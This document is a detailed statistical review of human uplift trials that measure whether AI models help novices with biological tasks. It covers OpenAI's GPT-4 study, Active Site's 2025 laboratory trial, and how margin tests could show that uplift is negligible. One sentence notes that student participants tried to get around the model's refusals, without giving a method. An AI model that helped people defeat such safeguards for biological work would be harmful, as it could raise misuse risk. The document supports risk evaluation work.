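
### Other choices that make a null result more likely

OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which made uplift easier to detect. A two-sided test at the 5% level uses half of its allowance for false positives on the possibility that GPT-4 made people perform worse. With 25 people per group, a two-sided test would have raised the smallest detectable effect from about 0.7 to about 0.8 standard deviations, and OpenAI would have needed about a quarter more participants to detect the smaller effect. However, a one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.10,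 so the significant result in the footnote may be weaker than readers used to two-sided tests would assume.

Splitting scores at a threshold had the opposite effect. To see whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI also counted how many people in each group scored 8 or more for accuracy. It had good reason to look at high scores, since in principle only a 10 means that a participant would have completed the step, but a threshold treats a 7 the same as a 1. If scores follow a bell curve and one person in ten reaches the cut-off, comparing the shares who reach it gives only about a third as much information about a small improvement across the whole group as comparing averages does. Testing 25 people this way is then about as informative as comparing averages with nine.

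Marcus said that cut-offs in general throw information away, and he called OpenAI's cut-off of 8 arbitrary. OpenAI also tried others. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, but 9 and 10 produced a floor effect because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. When OpenAI counted the total number of high scores using cut-offs of 7 and 8, it described the experts' gains as "moderately large" but not significant.

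OpenAI compared the counts on each task using Barnard's exact test. Exact tests calculate probabilities directly from the possible counts instead of using an approximation that works only for large samples. They keep the false positive rate at or below 5% whatever the underlying success rate. With small counts, the actual rate is usually lower than 5%, which reduces the test's power. Barnard's test is less strict than Fisher's better-known exact test. For 4 of 25 against 1 of 25, the one-sided p-value is about 0.12 with Barnard's test and 0.17 with Fisher's. Even 5 of 25 against 1 of 25 would narrowly miss the 5% threshold with Barnard's test, before correcting for multiple tests.

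The marking scheme probably added noise too. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps. Walsh objected that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI reasoned that failing at a basic step would prevent success later, which is fair if the goal is to predict whether an attack would work. But the scheme makes the scores a less precise measure of what people learned from the model.

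Two other features of the study may have diluted the effect. Participants with GPT-4 did not have to use it, and some never did. The students' standard model also refused some requests, and they spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The subgroup comparison between experts and students is hard to interpret because the two cohorts differed in both expertise and model.

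OpenAI fixed that last problem in its next study. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version without refusals. The tasks covered the same five stages. But OpenAI reported the results as pass rates, which again reduce each answer to pass or fail.

### Advice on corrections since 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that the main weakness of its analysis was the correction, which was designed to prevent the error it considered less serious. It wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, but that for evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives", because they make a tripwire less reliable. It called for statistical methods better suited to capturing risk.

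Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections for the same reason, and they warn that corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. They ask researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. With both p-values, readers can see whether a null result depends on the correction.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name a single primary outcome before the study begins, or a combined score with weights justified in advance. Other outcomes can then be exploratory. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome in advance, it could have reported the result in its footnote as its main finding. However, with 25 people per group, the guidelines' threshold of 0.005 for novel claims would reduce power about as much as correcting for ten tests.

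Much of the other recent advice comes from research that ranks AI models against each other, where the usual worry is that a company will claim to be ahead when it isn't. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that testing every pair of models creates a multiple-comparisons problem, and cites earlier work showing that uncorrected tests produce unstable rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, ranks nine models and corrects for all 36 possible pairs, although it highlights only the eight adjacent pairs. It argues that a correction should cover every comparison the researchers performed, even those they don't report.

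By that standard, OpenAI was right to correct for all 50 tests if it wanted to claim uplift on a particular task. The correction is less useful for a company that wants to reassure people, because each extra outcome it measures makes it harder to find uplift on any of them. A developer could make a significant result less likely by adding metrics that were unlikely to show much, such as time taken and self-rated difficulty. Active Site, which ran a laboratory trial in 2025, chose not to correct its secondary outcomes for multiple tests.

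The choice of correction matters even more when significance is part of the definition of risk. Gupta and colleagues write that developers' safety frameworks largely require uplift to be "material", which they take to mean both statistically significant and meaningful in size. Under that definition, a stricter correction can make a large uplift immaterial without any change in the data. They recommend setting the criteria in advance, which at least prevents a developer from choosing the correction after seeing the results.

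The problem mostly disappears if the developer has to show that uplift is small. Suppose it wants to claim that uplift is below the margin on all 50 outcomes and runs a one-sided margin test at the 5% level for each. It can make the claim only if every test passes. A margin test wrongly passes a dangerous outcome at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 5%, however many other tests there are. No correction is needed, and adding outcomes makes the claim harder to establish.

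*STREAM (ChemBio)* noted in 2025 that AI evaluation had no design or reporting standards for human uplift studies, and it pointed researchers to guidelines for clinical trials. Statistical error does not seem to be practitioners' main worry. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had worked on uplift studies. They organised the challenges by type of validity but left out statistical conclusion validity, because the experts were concerned about other problems, such as changing models and unclear baselines. Yet the median study they discussed had 110 participants, about the same as OpenAI's 100.

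Some developers still run much smaller trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether the company's model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The company found no statistically significant difference. It acknowledged that individual submissions could substantially affect the averages, but still concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

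## Active Site's laboratory trial of 2025

RAND and OpenAI tested whether AI models help people write plans and answer questions. Making a virus also takes practical skill, and a novice who gets a correct protocol from a chatbot may still be unable to carry it out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities in synthetic biology, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work by giving 153 of them access to a laboratory for eight weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people with AI models did not do significantly better on the main outcome than people with only the internet.

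The participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a baseline arm, which could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to an AI arm, which could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so refusals should have been less of a problem than in RAND's study. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to an arm. Four people in the baseline arm admitted to using AI anyway, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

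The trial had five tasks: micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production (making a harmless virus) and RNA quantification (measuring how much RNA a sample contains). Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence", and the main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three. Participants knew the goal of each task and had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them a protocol or showed them what to do. They could try each task as often as they liked.

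The people who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and the full analysis plan during it, before they knew who had been in which arm.

### Nine completions

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the baseline arm (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value is 0.759. If the AI models made no difference, each of the nine people who finished was about equally likely to come from either arm, and four or more of them would come from the AI arm about three times out of four. A p-value below 0.05 would have required at least eight of the nine to be in the AI arm.

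Active Site notes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. The ratio was 0.79, but two more completions in the AI arm would have raised it to 1.18, and two fewer would have lowered it to 0.39.

The result looks more informative as a difference than as a ratio. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the AI arm, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Under the trial's conditions, access to AI probably produced fewer than seven extra completions per hundred novices. But so few novices succeeded without AI that seven more per hundred would have more than doubled the success rate.

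### How the trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. From pilot work, they assumed that 53% of the baseline arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. If the tasks were independent, 13% would succeed at all three. But people who are good at cell culture are probably also good at virus production, and the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.4 between those two tasks, which raises the figure to 18.8%. They assumed that 40.4% of the AI arm would succeed at all three. A one-sided test with about 75 people in each arm has 90% power to detect that difference.

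The assumption for cell culture was about right, since 55% of the baseline arm succeeded at it. But only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, and very few managed all three. This is a floor effect. If hardly anyone in either arm succeeds, a trial with a respectable number of participants carries little information about the ratio between them. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is

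√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

and nearly all of it comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend on the number of completions and not on the number of participants. At the planned success rates, there would have been about 14 completions in the baseline arm and 31 in the AI arm, and the standard error would have been about 0.28. The 95% interval would then have extended by a factor of about 1.7 on either side of the estimate. With nine completions, the same formula gives a factor of 3.6. To have 90% power to detect a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 350 people in each arm.

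The researchers made two changes to reduce the floor effect, but these helped little with the core sequence. On the second day, they introduced an easier standard for micropipetting so that more people could move on to the other tasks. After the trial but before unblinding, they lowered the threshold for success at virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one.

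Hong and colleagues also recalculated the trial's power using the baseline arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, and got about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio compares the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, in the two arms. Here, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and an odds ratio of 3 means a rise to about 17.4%. If AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would have failed to detect it about two times out of three.

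Even these figures are probably too high for the test that the researchers used. They had registered a z-test, which assumes that the difference between two success rates follows a bell curve. This is a poor approximation with four or five successes in each arm, so before unblinding they sensibly switched to Fisher's exact test in their analysis plan. But Fisher's test is conservative with small counts. By a rough calculation, its power is about a quarter for an odds ratio of 2 and just under 60% for an odds ratio of 3.

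Calculating power after seeing the data requires care, and the worst way to do it is to use the effect the study observed. This only restates the p-value, so power is always low when the result is not significant. In this trial, the AI arm did slightly worse, so a one-sided test had less than 3% power to detect the observed effect, which is no evidence about uplift. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the odds ratios themselves and taking only the baseline success rate from the data.

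Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%. Over that range, a z-test's power to detect an odds ratio of 2 rises from about 20% to about 50%.

A confidence interval can also exclude an effect that the trial had a fair chance of missing. Even on the researchers' figures, the trial had only 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. That odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.65, just above the top of the 95% interval, so the data narrowly exclude it.

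### Results for the separate tasks

More people succeeded at the individual tasks than at the whole sequence, so these results are less noisy.

| Task | Baseline arm | AI arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
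| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks and came closest to significance on cell culture. Under the z-test that the researchers first registered, the cell culture result would have been significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.042. Fisher's test was the better choice for the core sequence, but the z-test works well for cell culture because 95 people succeeded at it.

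The difference in cell culture success was significant even with Fisher's test (p = 0.025) when the researchers counted only the 128 people who followed the study through, which mostly meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this analysis, 51 of 64 people succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it. The gap of 11 people was the same as among all 153. The p-value fell because the analysis dropped 25 people, most of whom had failed, and the same gap is less likely to arise by chance in a smaller group.

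Such an analysis can be biased. Randomisation makes the two arms comparable at the start, but people decide during the trial whether to stay, and AI could affect who does. If it discouraged the weakest participants and they left, the AI arm's results would look better than they should. There is little sign of this here, since 13 people dropped out of one analysis group and 12 out of the other, but the people who left could still have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues therefore treated the analysis of all participants as primary. They did not correct for testing several tasks, and neither p-value for cell culture would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes.

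The AI arm also did better on other measures of cell culture. Its participants succeeded about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02) and needed a median of three attempts instead of four. So AI probably helped somewhat with this task. The size of the effect is harder to compare with the other tasks, because more than half of the baseline arm succeeded, so the ratio of success rates could not have been higher than 1.8 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded.

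The tasks were not independent, because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Part of the AI arm's lead in virus production therefore came from more of its members qualifying to attempt it. Among those who had succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 with AI (26%) and 9 of 42 without it (21%) produced the virus.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 smaller steps, such as requesting materials. For 21 of these steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI arm. Active Site's own summary counts 16 out of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the steps are nested and the same people worked on all the tasks. Anyone who completes the last step of a task has also completed the ones before it, so an arm that gets more people started will tend to lead at every later step.

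The researchers summarised progress on each task by estimating an odds ratio for how much further people got with AI. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This method assumes that AI improves the odds by the same factor at every step. That looks doubtful for cloning, where the AI arm led at every step except the last, which determines whether the task succeeds.

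One of those steps was also misleading. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI arm as requesting the correct materials. But many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and later used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked.

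Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. The original count, 12 successes out of 56, had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable combination and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. The 41% describes only people with AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

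### The Bayesian estimate

Because the separate tests had little power, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian statistical model to all five tasks together after the trial. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different effects are before the data, and updates it with the data. In simplified form, their model is

log odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI on that task

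The effect of AI can differ between tasks, but the five effects come from a single bell curve, and the researchers estimate the centre and width of that curve from the same data. This produces partial pooling. Analysing each task alone would ignore the other four, and lumping all the tasks together would assume that AI helps equally with each of them. With partial pooling, the estimate for each task moves towards the average, and noisy estimates move further. The weight on a task's own data is roughly

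τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

where τ is the spread of the true effects across tasks and s is the standard error of the estimate for that task. On the log odds scale, s is about 0.34 for cell culture and 0.6 for RNA quantification, which had only 13 successes. If τ were 0.4, the estimate for cell culture would rest 58% on its own data and 42% on the average, while the estimate for RNA quantification would rest only 31% on its own data.

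This analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. The estimate is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because most of the information comes from successes at the individual tasks, where the AI arm usually did better.

The researchers also simulated a task that was not in the trial by drawing a new effect from the bell curve. For this "typical" task, the risk ratio is 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helps is 85.5%. In their discussion, they describe the interval's upper end as "excluding effects over 2.6X".

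By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper end of the ordinary confidence interval for the core sequence. That interval comes directly from nine completions and concerns success at three tasks in a row, whereas the Bayesian 2.62 comes from pooling the results for all five tasks and concerns a single hypothetical task.

AI's effect on a whole workflow can exceed the upper bound for any single task, because gains multiply when every step has to succeed. If AI raised the success rate 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three 2.9-fold. When planning the trial, the researchers also expected a larger gain for the sequence than for any one task, with ratios of about 1.1 for cell culture, 1.5 for cloning, 1.5 for virus production and 2.1 for the sequence. A real attempt would also involve steps that the trial left out, such as acquiring materials,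 setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project.

The bound also depends on the statistical model. The result for a simulated new task depends directly on how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, and five tasks are very few for estimating that variation. The researchers chose the tasks to represent a workflow, so there is no strong reason to treat them as a random sample of laboratory tasks. They compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Allowing for differences in personal skill improved the predictions a lot, but partial pooling across tasks barely improved them (a score of −309.0, against −310.8 without it). The four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

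The prior matters too, especially when successes are rare. To see how much it matters for the nine completions, suppose the prior for the logarithm of the risk ratio is a normal distribution centred on no effect.

| Risk ratios that hold 95% of the prior | Upper end of the 95% credible interval for the core sequence |
|---|---|
| Almost anything | 2.8 |
| 0.14 to 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 to 2.7 | 2.0 |

Each row uses the same data, but a researcher who starts out sceptical of large effects gets a lower upper bound. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as weakly informative, but they published their code, so anyone can rerun the analysis with different priors. Even if the model and its priors are right, there is still a 2.5% probability that uplift on a typical task exceeds 2.62.

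### What experts predicted

While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast for the core sequence | Baseline arm | AI arm | Difference in points | Ratio |
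|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Result (95% interval) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Nearly everyone overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, although the order was the same in more than three-quarters of their resampled datasets.

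The forecasters predicted differences in success rate that all lie above the trial's interval for the difference, but the ratios they predicted all lie inside its interval for the ratio. If 16% of novices could complete the sequence with AI, as the superforecasters expected, four or fewer successes among 77 would occur less than 1% of the time. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the forecasters overestimated novices' success rates, and much weaker evidence that they overestimated the factor by which AI helps. The virologists, who were worst at predicting success rates, predicted the smallest ratio.

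Three months later, after 65 of the forecasters had learned the result, Parry and colleagues asked them again for the probability that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. A modest change seems about right, because the trial showed that the laboratory work is hard for novices but did not rule out that AI doubles their chances of success.

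The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the baseline arm succeeded. That result would have raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate to roughly double the outbreak risk.

### How people interpreted the result

Hong and colleagues concluded that AI models from mid-2025 did not "substantially" increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. The modest benefit is well supported for cell culture. The claim of no substantial increase is fair for the number of extra completions but less so for the ratio. They did not set a margin for "substantially" in advance, and their interval for the ratio includes both a doubling and a halving. They acknowledge that the low success rates limit what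 the main result can show. Active Site describes its intervals as wide but expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

One of the people who ran the trial discussed it in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, so the post is not an independent review. It argues that the trial was very informative because it surprised most of the forecasters and established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, policymakers will have something to compare it with.

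The same post warns that a trial may underestimate real-world help because it measures what participants manage to get out of a model. In this trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though showing a model a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. Someone with more time or better tools might get more help. The trial tested only novices, and the post argues that trials with experts will be harder to run but are essential for other threats. Subgroup tests did not identify any group of novices that gained clearly more than the rest.

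*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, an article in the Hindustan Times, took the trial as a sign that AI models still needed to improve as laboratory assistants. It quotes Joe Torres, a co-author of the study, saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found the same in the cloning conversations. They disagree with commentators who thought the null result confirmed that hands-on skill protects against misuse, because choosing the right pieces of DNA is a purely computational problem. They found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions better, and they suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find more uplift.

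How long the result stays useful depends on why novices failed. If they failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better advice would help them little, and the null result might hold for later models. If they failed largely because the advice was wrong, the result describes models that companies have since replaced. The reanalysis supports the second explanation for cloning, the task where the AI arm fell behind. Its implications for virus production, at which only 23 people succeeded, are less clear.

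The contrast with work on a computer also fits either explanation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but they answered questions and wrote code, so they could often use a model's answer directly. That estimate also comes from few participants, ten from outside the sciences who did the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 with a scientific background who did the coding tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses both studies and calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to assess these risks empirically.

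METR's post recommends running such trials about every six months, independently of product launches, because companies released four new frontier models while this one was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would add little to the cost. By late 2026, no group appeared to have published a repeat with newer models.

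A repeat of the same size might miss a real effect. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence in a 2026 trial, and 11% in a 2030 trial. If the baseline arm stayed at 6.6%, a trial with about 77 people in each arm would have at most a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise to 11% in the AI arm. A trial would need about 500 people in each arm to have 80% power.

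## How a trial could show that uplift is negligible

Hong and colleagues call the Active Site trial a superiority trial, meaning that its main test assumed no uplift. To show that uplift was negligible, researchers would instead have to assume a worrying amount of uplift and collect enough data to reject that assumption. Drug researchers have run trials like this for decades. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published such a trial on AI and dangerous tasks.

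### Two one-sided tests

The standard method, two one-sided tests, comes from the regulation of generic drugs, where a company has to show that its copy delivers about as much of the drug to the bloodstream as the original. Schuirmann, then at the US Food and Drug Administration, made the case for it in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). The researcher fixes an interval of acceptable differences, runs a one-sided test against each end, and declares equivalence only if the tests rule out a true difference outside the interval.

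For a risk ratio, the interval usually runs from 1/M to M, where M is the margin. If r is the observed ratio and SE is the standard error of its logarithm, the data have to satisfy two conditions:

(ln M − ln r) ÷ SE ≥ 1.645

(ln r + ln M) ÷ SE ≥ 1.645

The top condition rules out a ratio of M or more, and the bottom one rules out a ratio of 1/M or less. Both hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval fits between 1/M and M. The interval is 90% because each test has an error rate of up to 5%, which leaves 5% at each end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true ratio can't be too high and too low at once.

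The 90% interval for the core sequence runs from about 0.28 to 2.2, calculated with the method that Hong and colleagues used for their 95% interval. With a margin of 2, the whole interval would have to lie between 0.5 and 2 to show that uplift is negligible, but it extends past both limits.

For misuse, the only concern is uplift above the margin, so researchers can drop the lower test, as *Equivalence Tests* allows, and check only whether the top of the 90% interval lies below the margin. Medical non-inferiority trials also need only one test, the lower one. If the model truly makes no difference, a trial that has to pass both tests needs almost 40% more participants than one that has to pass only the upper test.

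Before this method became standard, many drug researchers used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They tested for a difference, and if they found none, they declared the drugs equivalent as long as they estimated that the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference that mattered. AI evaluators use the same reasoning when they report that a study had 80% power to detect a doubling and found nothing significant.

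Schuirmann showed that the power approach can reward imprecision. Suppose that a difference of up to 20 units is acceptable, and two small studies each observe a difference of 10, one with a standard error of 6 and the other with a standard error of 2. Under the power approach, the imprecise study demonstrates equivalence because its difference is not significant. The precise study does not, because its difference is significant, even though it gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Under the two one-sided tests, only the precise study demonstrates equivalence, as it should. The power approach also doesn't hold its error rate at 5%. Schuirmann found that it could wrongly declare equivalence almost 10% of the time in a study of moderate size, and this figure approaches 20% as studies get larger.

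The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues comes closer than most uplift research to using a margin. It tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and had 527 participants. The researchers decided beforehand that a gain had to be at least 10% of the scoring scale to count as material. It also had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model. Only the radiological plans met these criteria.

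But no uplift was still the default conclusion. If the true gain on some score were exactly 10% of the scale, the observed gain would be below 10% about half the time in each comparison, so that score would meet the criteria less than half the time. After Amazon changed the model to reduce the radiological uplift, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests. That result also does not show that the true gain is below 10%.

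Amazon could have used the same 10% as a margin. In the biological part of the study, 49 people planned from scratch with the model and 90 without it. If scores had a standard deviation of 20% of the scale, the upper bound would have been above the observed gain by about 6% of the scale. Any observed gain below about 4% would have shown that the true gain was under the margin.

### How many people the trial would need

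The number of people required in each arm for a one-sided margin test is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₀)/p₀] ÷ (ln M − ln R)²

where p₀ is the success rate without AI, p₁ is the rate with it, and R is the true risk ratio, p₁/p₀. The number 1.645 sets the 5% limit on wrongly passing a dangerous model, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing a model whose true ratio is R. The term in square brackets is large when successes are rare, and the divisor is small when the true ratio is close to the margin.

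In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the baseline arm completed the core sequence. If AI makes no difference, each fraction in the brackets is 0.934/0.066, or about 14.15. To exclude a doubling, the trial would need

n = 6.18 × 28.3 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 365

people in each arm, or 730 in total. Active Site had 153. The table gives the number for other margins, and for two cases in which AI does help a little. One is a true ratio of 1.2, and the other is 1.32, which was Hong and colleagues' Bayesian estimate for the core sequence.

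| Margin to exclude | People per arm if AI makes no difference | If the true ratio is 1.2 | If the true ratio is 1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | about 80 | about 85 |
| 3 | 145 | about 190 | about 225 |
| 2 | 365 | about 610 | about 880 |
| 1.5 | 1,065 | about 3,200 | about 9,300 |

The columns on the right are more realistic for planning, because a model is unlikely to give no help at all. Researchers who assume a true ratio of exactly 1 will often run a trial too small to show that uplift is negligible, even for a model they would have considered harmless.

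The figures in the top row are rough. With 68 people per arm, the researchers would expect only four or five completions in each, and the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few. A team planning a trial of that size should simulate it first.

Raising the baseline success rate would reduce the number of participants needed more than any other change. If 20% of the baseline arm could complete the sequence, which is close to what Active Site had planned for, about 100 people per arm would be enough to rule out a doubling when AI makes no difference. If only 1% could complete it, the trial would need more than 2,500 per arm. Researchers could raise the rate by allowing more time or choosing an easier sequence, although results on an easier task may be weaker evidence of the real danger.

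Researchers could also split the task up. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, recommends dividing a protocol into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the Active Site trial, someone whose cells died could not try to produce the virus. If the trial had been split into segments, the researchers would have given that person healthy cells and let them continue.

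Suppose everyone attempted all three core tasks, and 55% of the baseline arm succeeded at cell culture, 18% at cloning and 21% at virus production. These are the baseline arm's actual rates, except that the rate for virus production counts only people who had succeeded at cell culture. If the three results were independent, researchers would need about 230 people per arm to exclude a doubling of the product of the three rates. That is well below 365, but the reduction would be smaller in practice because the same people attempt every task, so their results would be correlated. The product also isn't quite the same as the chance that one person completes all three tasks, since people who are good at one are probably good at the others.

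### Which margins the actual trial meets

The 90% interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.2, so the trial excludes any higher ratio at the one-sided 5% level. It therefore passes at margins of 5 (p < 0.001), 3 (p ≈ 0.01) and 2.5 (p ≈ 0.03). It narrowly fails at a margin of 2 (p ≈ 0.07) and clearly fails at 1.5 (p ≈ 0.16). Under the stricter 95% interval, which has an upper limit of 2.62, it would also fail at 2.5.

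A bound of 2.2 is lower than a trial of this size would usually produce. If AI made no difference, the trial had only about a 30% chance of excluding a doubling, and its chance of excluding a given margin reached 80% only for margins of about 4.5 or more. The bound was this low because the AI arm happened to have fewer completions than the baseline arm. One more completion in the AI arm would have raised it to about 2.6.

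Whether the trial passes also depends on whether the margin is a ratio or a difference. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds 6.6 percentage points. The one-sided upper bound on the difference in success rates is about 5.4 points, so the trial would meet a margin of 6.6 points even though it fails a margin of 2 on the ratio. This happens because nobody knows the true baseline rate. If it is really 4%, a gain of 5 points more than doubles it. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale as well as the size of the margin before the trial begins, because otherwise they could report whichever version passed.

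### Deriving a margin from a risk model

Statistical methods cannot determine the margin. Schuirmann wrote that it should be set by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician!", and *baymedr*, a software package for Bayesian analysis of equivalence trials, likewise leaves the choice to experts or regulators. Regulators of generic drugs have a conventional margin, but there is no agreed margin for AI misuse. Anthropic has set numerical cut-offs for its planning trials, but a cut-off for signalling concern is not necessarily a good definition of negligible uplift.

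One way to derive a margin is to work backwards from the amount of extra harm that society would accept. Suppose that N people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a probability p of succeeding without AI. If AI multiplies the chance of success by R, the number of extra successes each year is N × p × (R − 1). If the largest acceptable number is T, the margin is

M = 1 + T ÷ (N × p)

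For example, if 50 people a year try and each has a 0.2% chance, one succeeds every ten years on average. If regulators would accept at most one extra success every 50 years, the margin is a 1.2-fold increase in the success rate. At the Active Site trial's baseline rate, a trial would need more than 5,000 people per arm to rule out an increase that large.

The true margin might be even stricter, because AI could also encourage more people to try. If it increased the number of attempts by 10%, a 1.2-fold limit on successes would allow only a 1.09-fold gain in each person's chances. The margin for one stage of an attack also has to be stricter than the margin for the whole attack. If the overall limit is a doubling and AI might help equally with three stages, the chance of success at each stage can rise only by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Excluding a gain of that size takes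 nine times as many people as excluding a doubling.

All of these inputs are very uncertain. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack, and a ratio measured in novices with a 6.6% success rate may not hold for attackers with a 0.2% success rate. The calculation is still useful because it shows the assumptions behind calling uplift "negligible", so people can argue about each one separately.

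Forecasts offer another starting point for choosing the margin. The forecasters who predicted the result of the Active Site trial expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of a catastrophic outbreak. If the risk rises in proportion to the gain, a doubling of laboratory success would raise it by about a quarter, from 0.3% to a little under 0.4% in 2028. A regulator could then ask whether that increase is tolerable. Many people would say it isn't, which would make a margin of 2 too generous.

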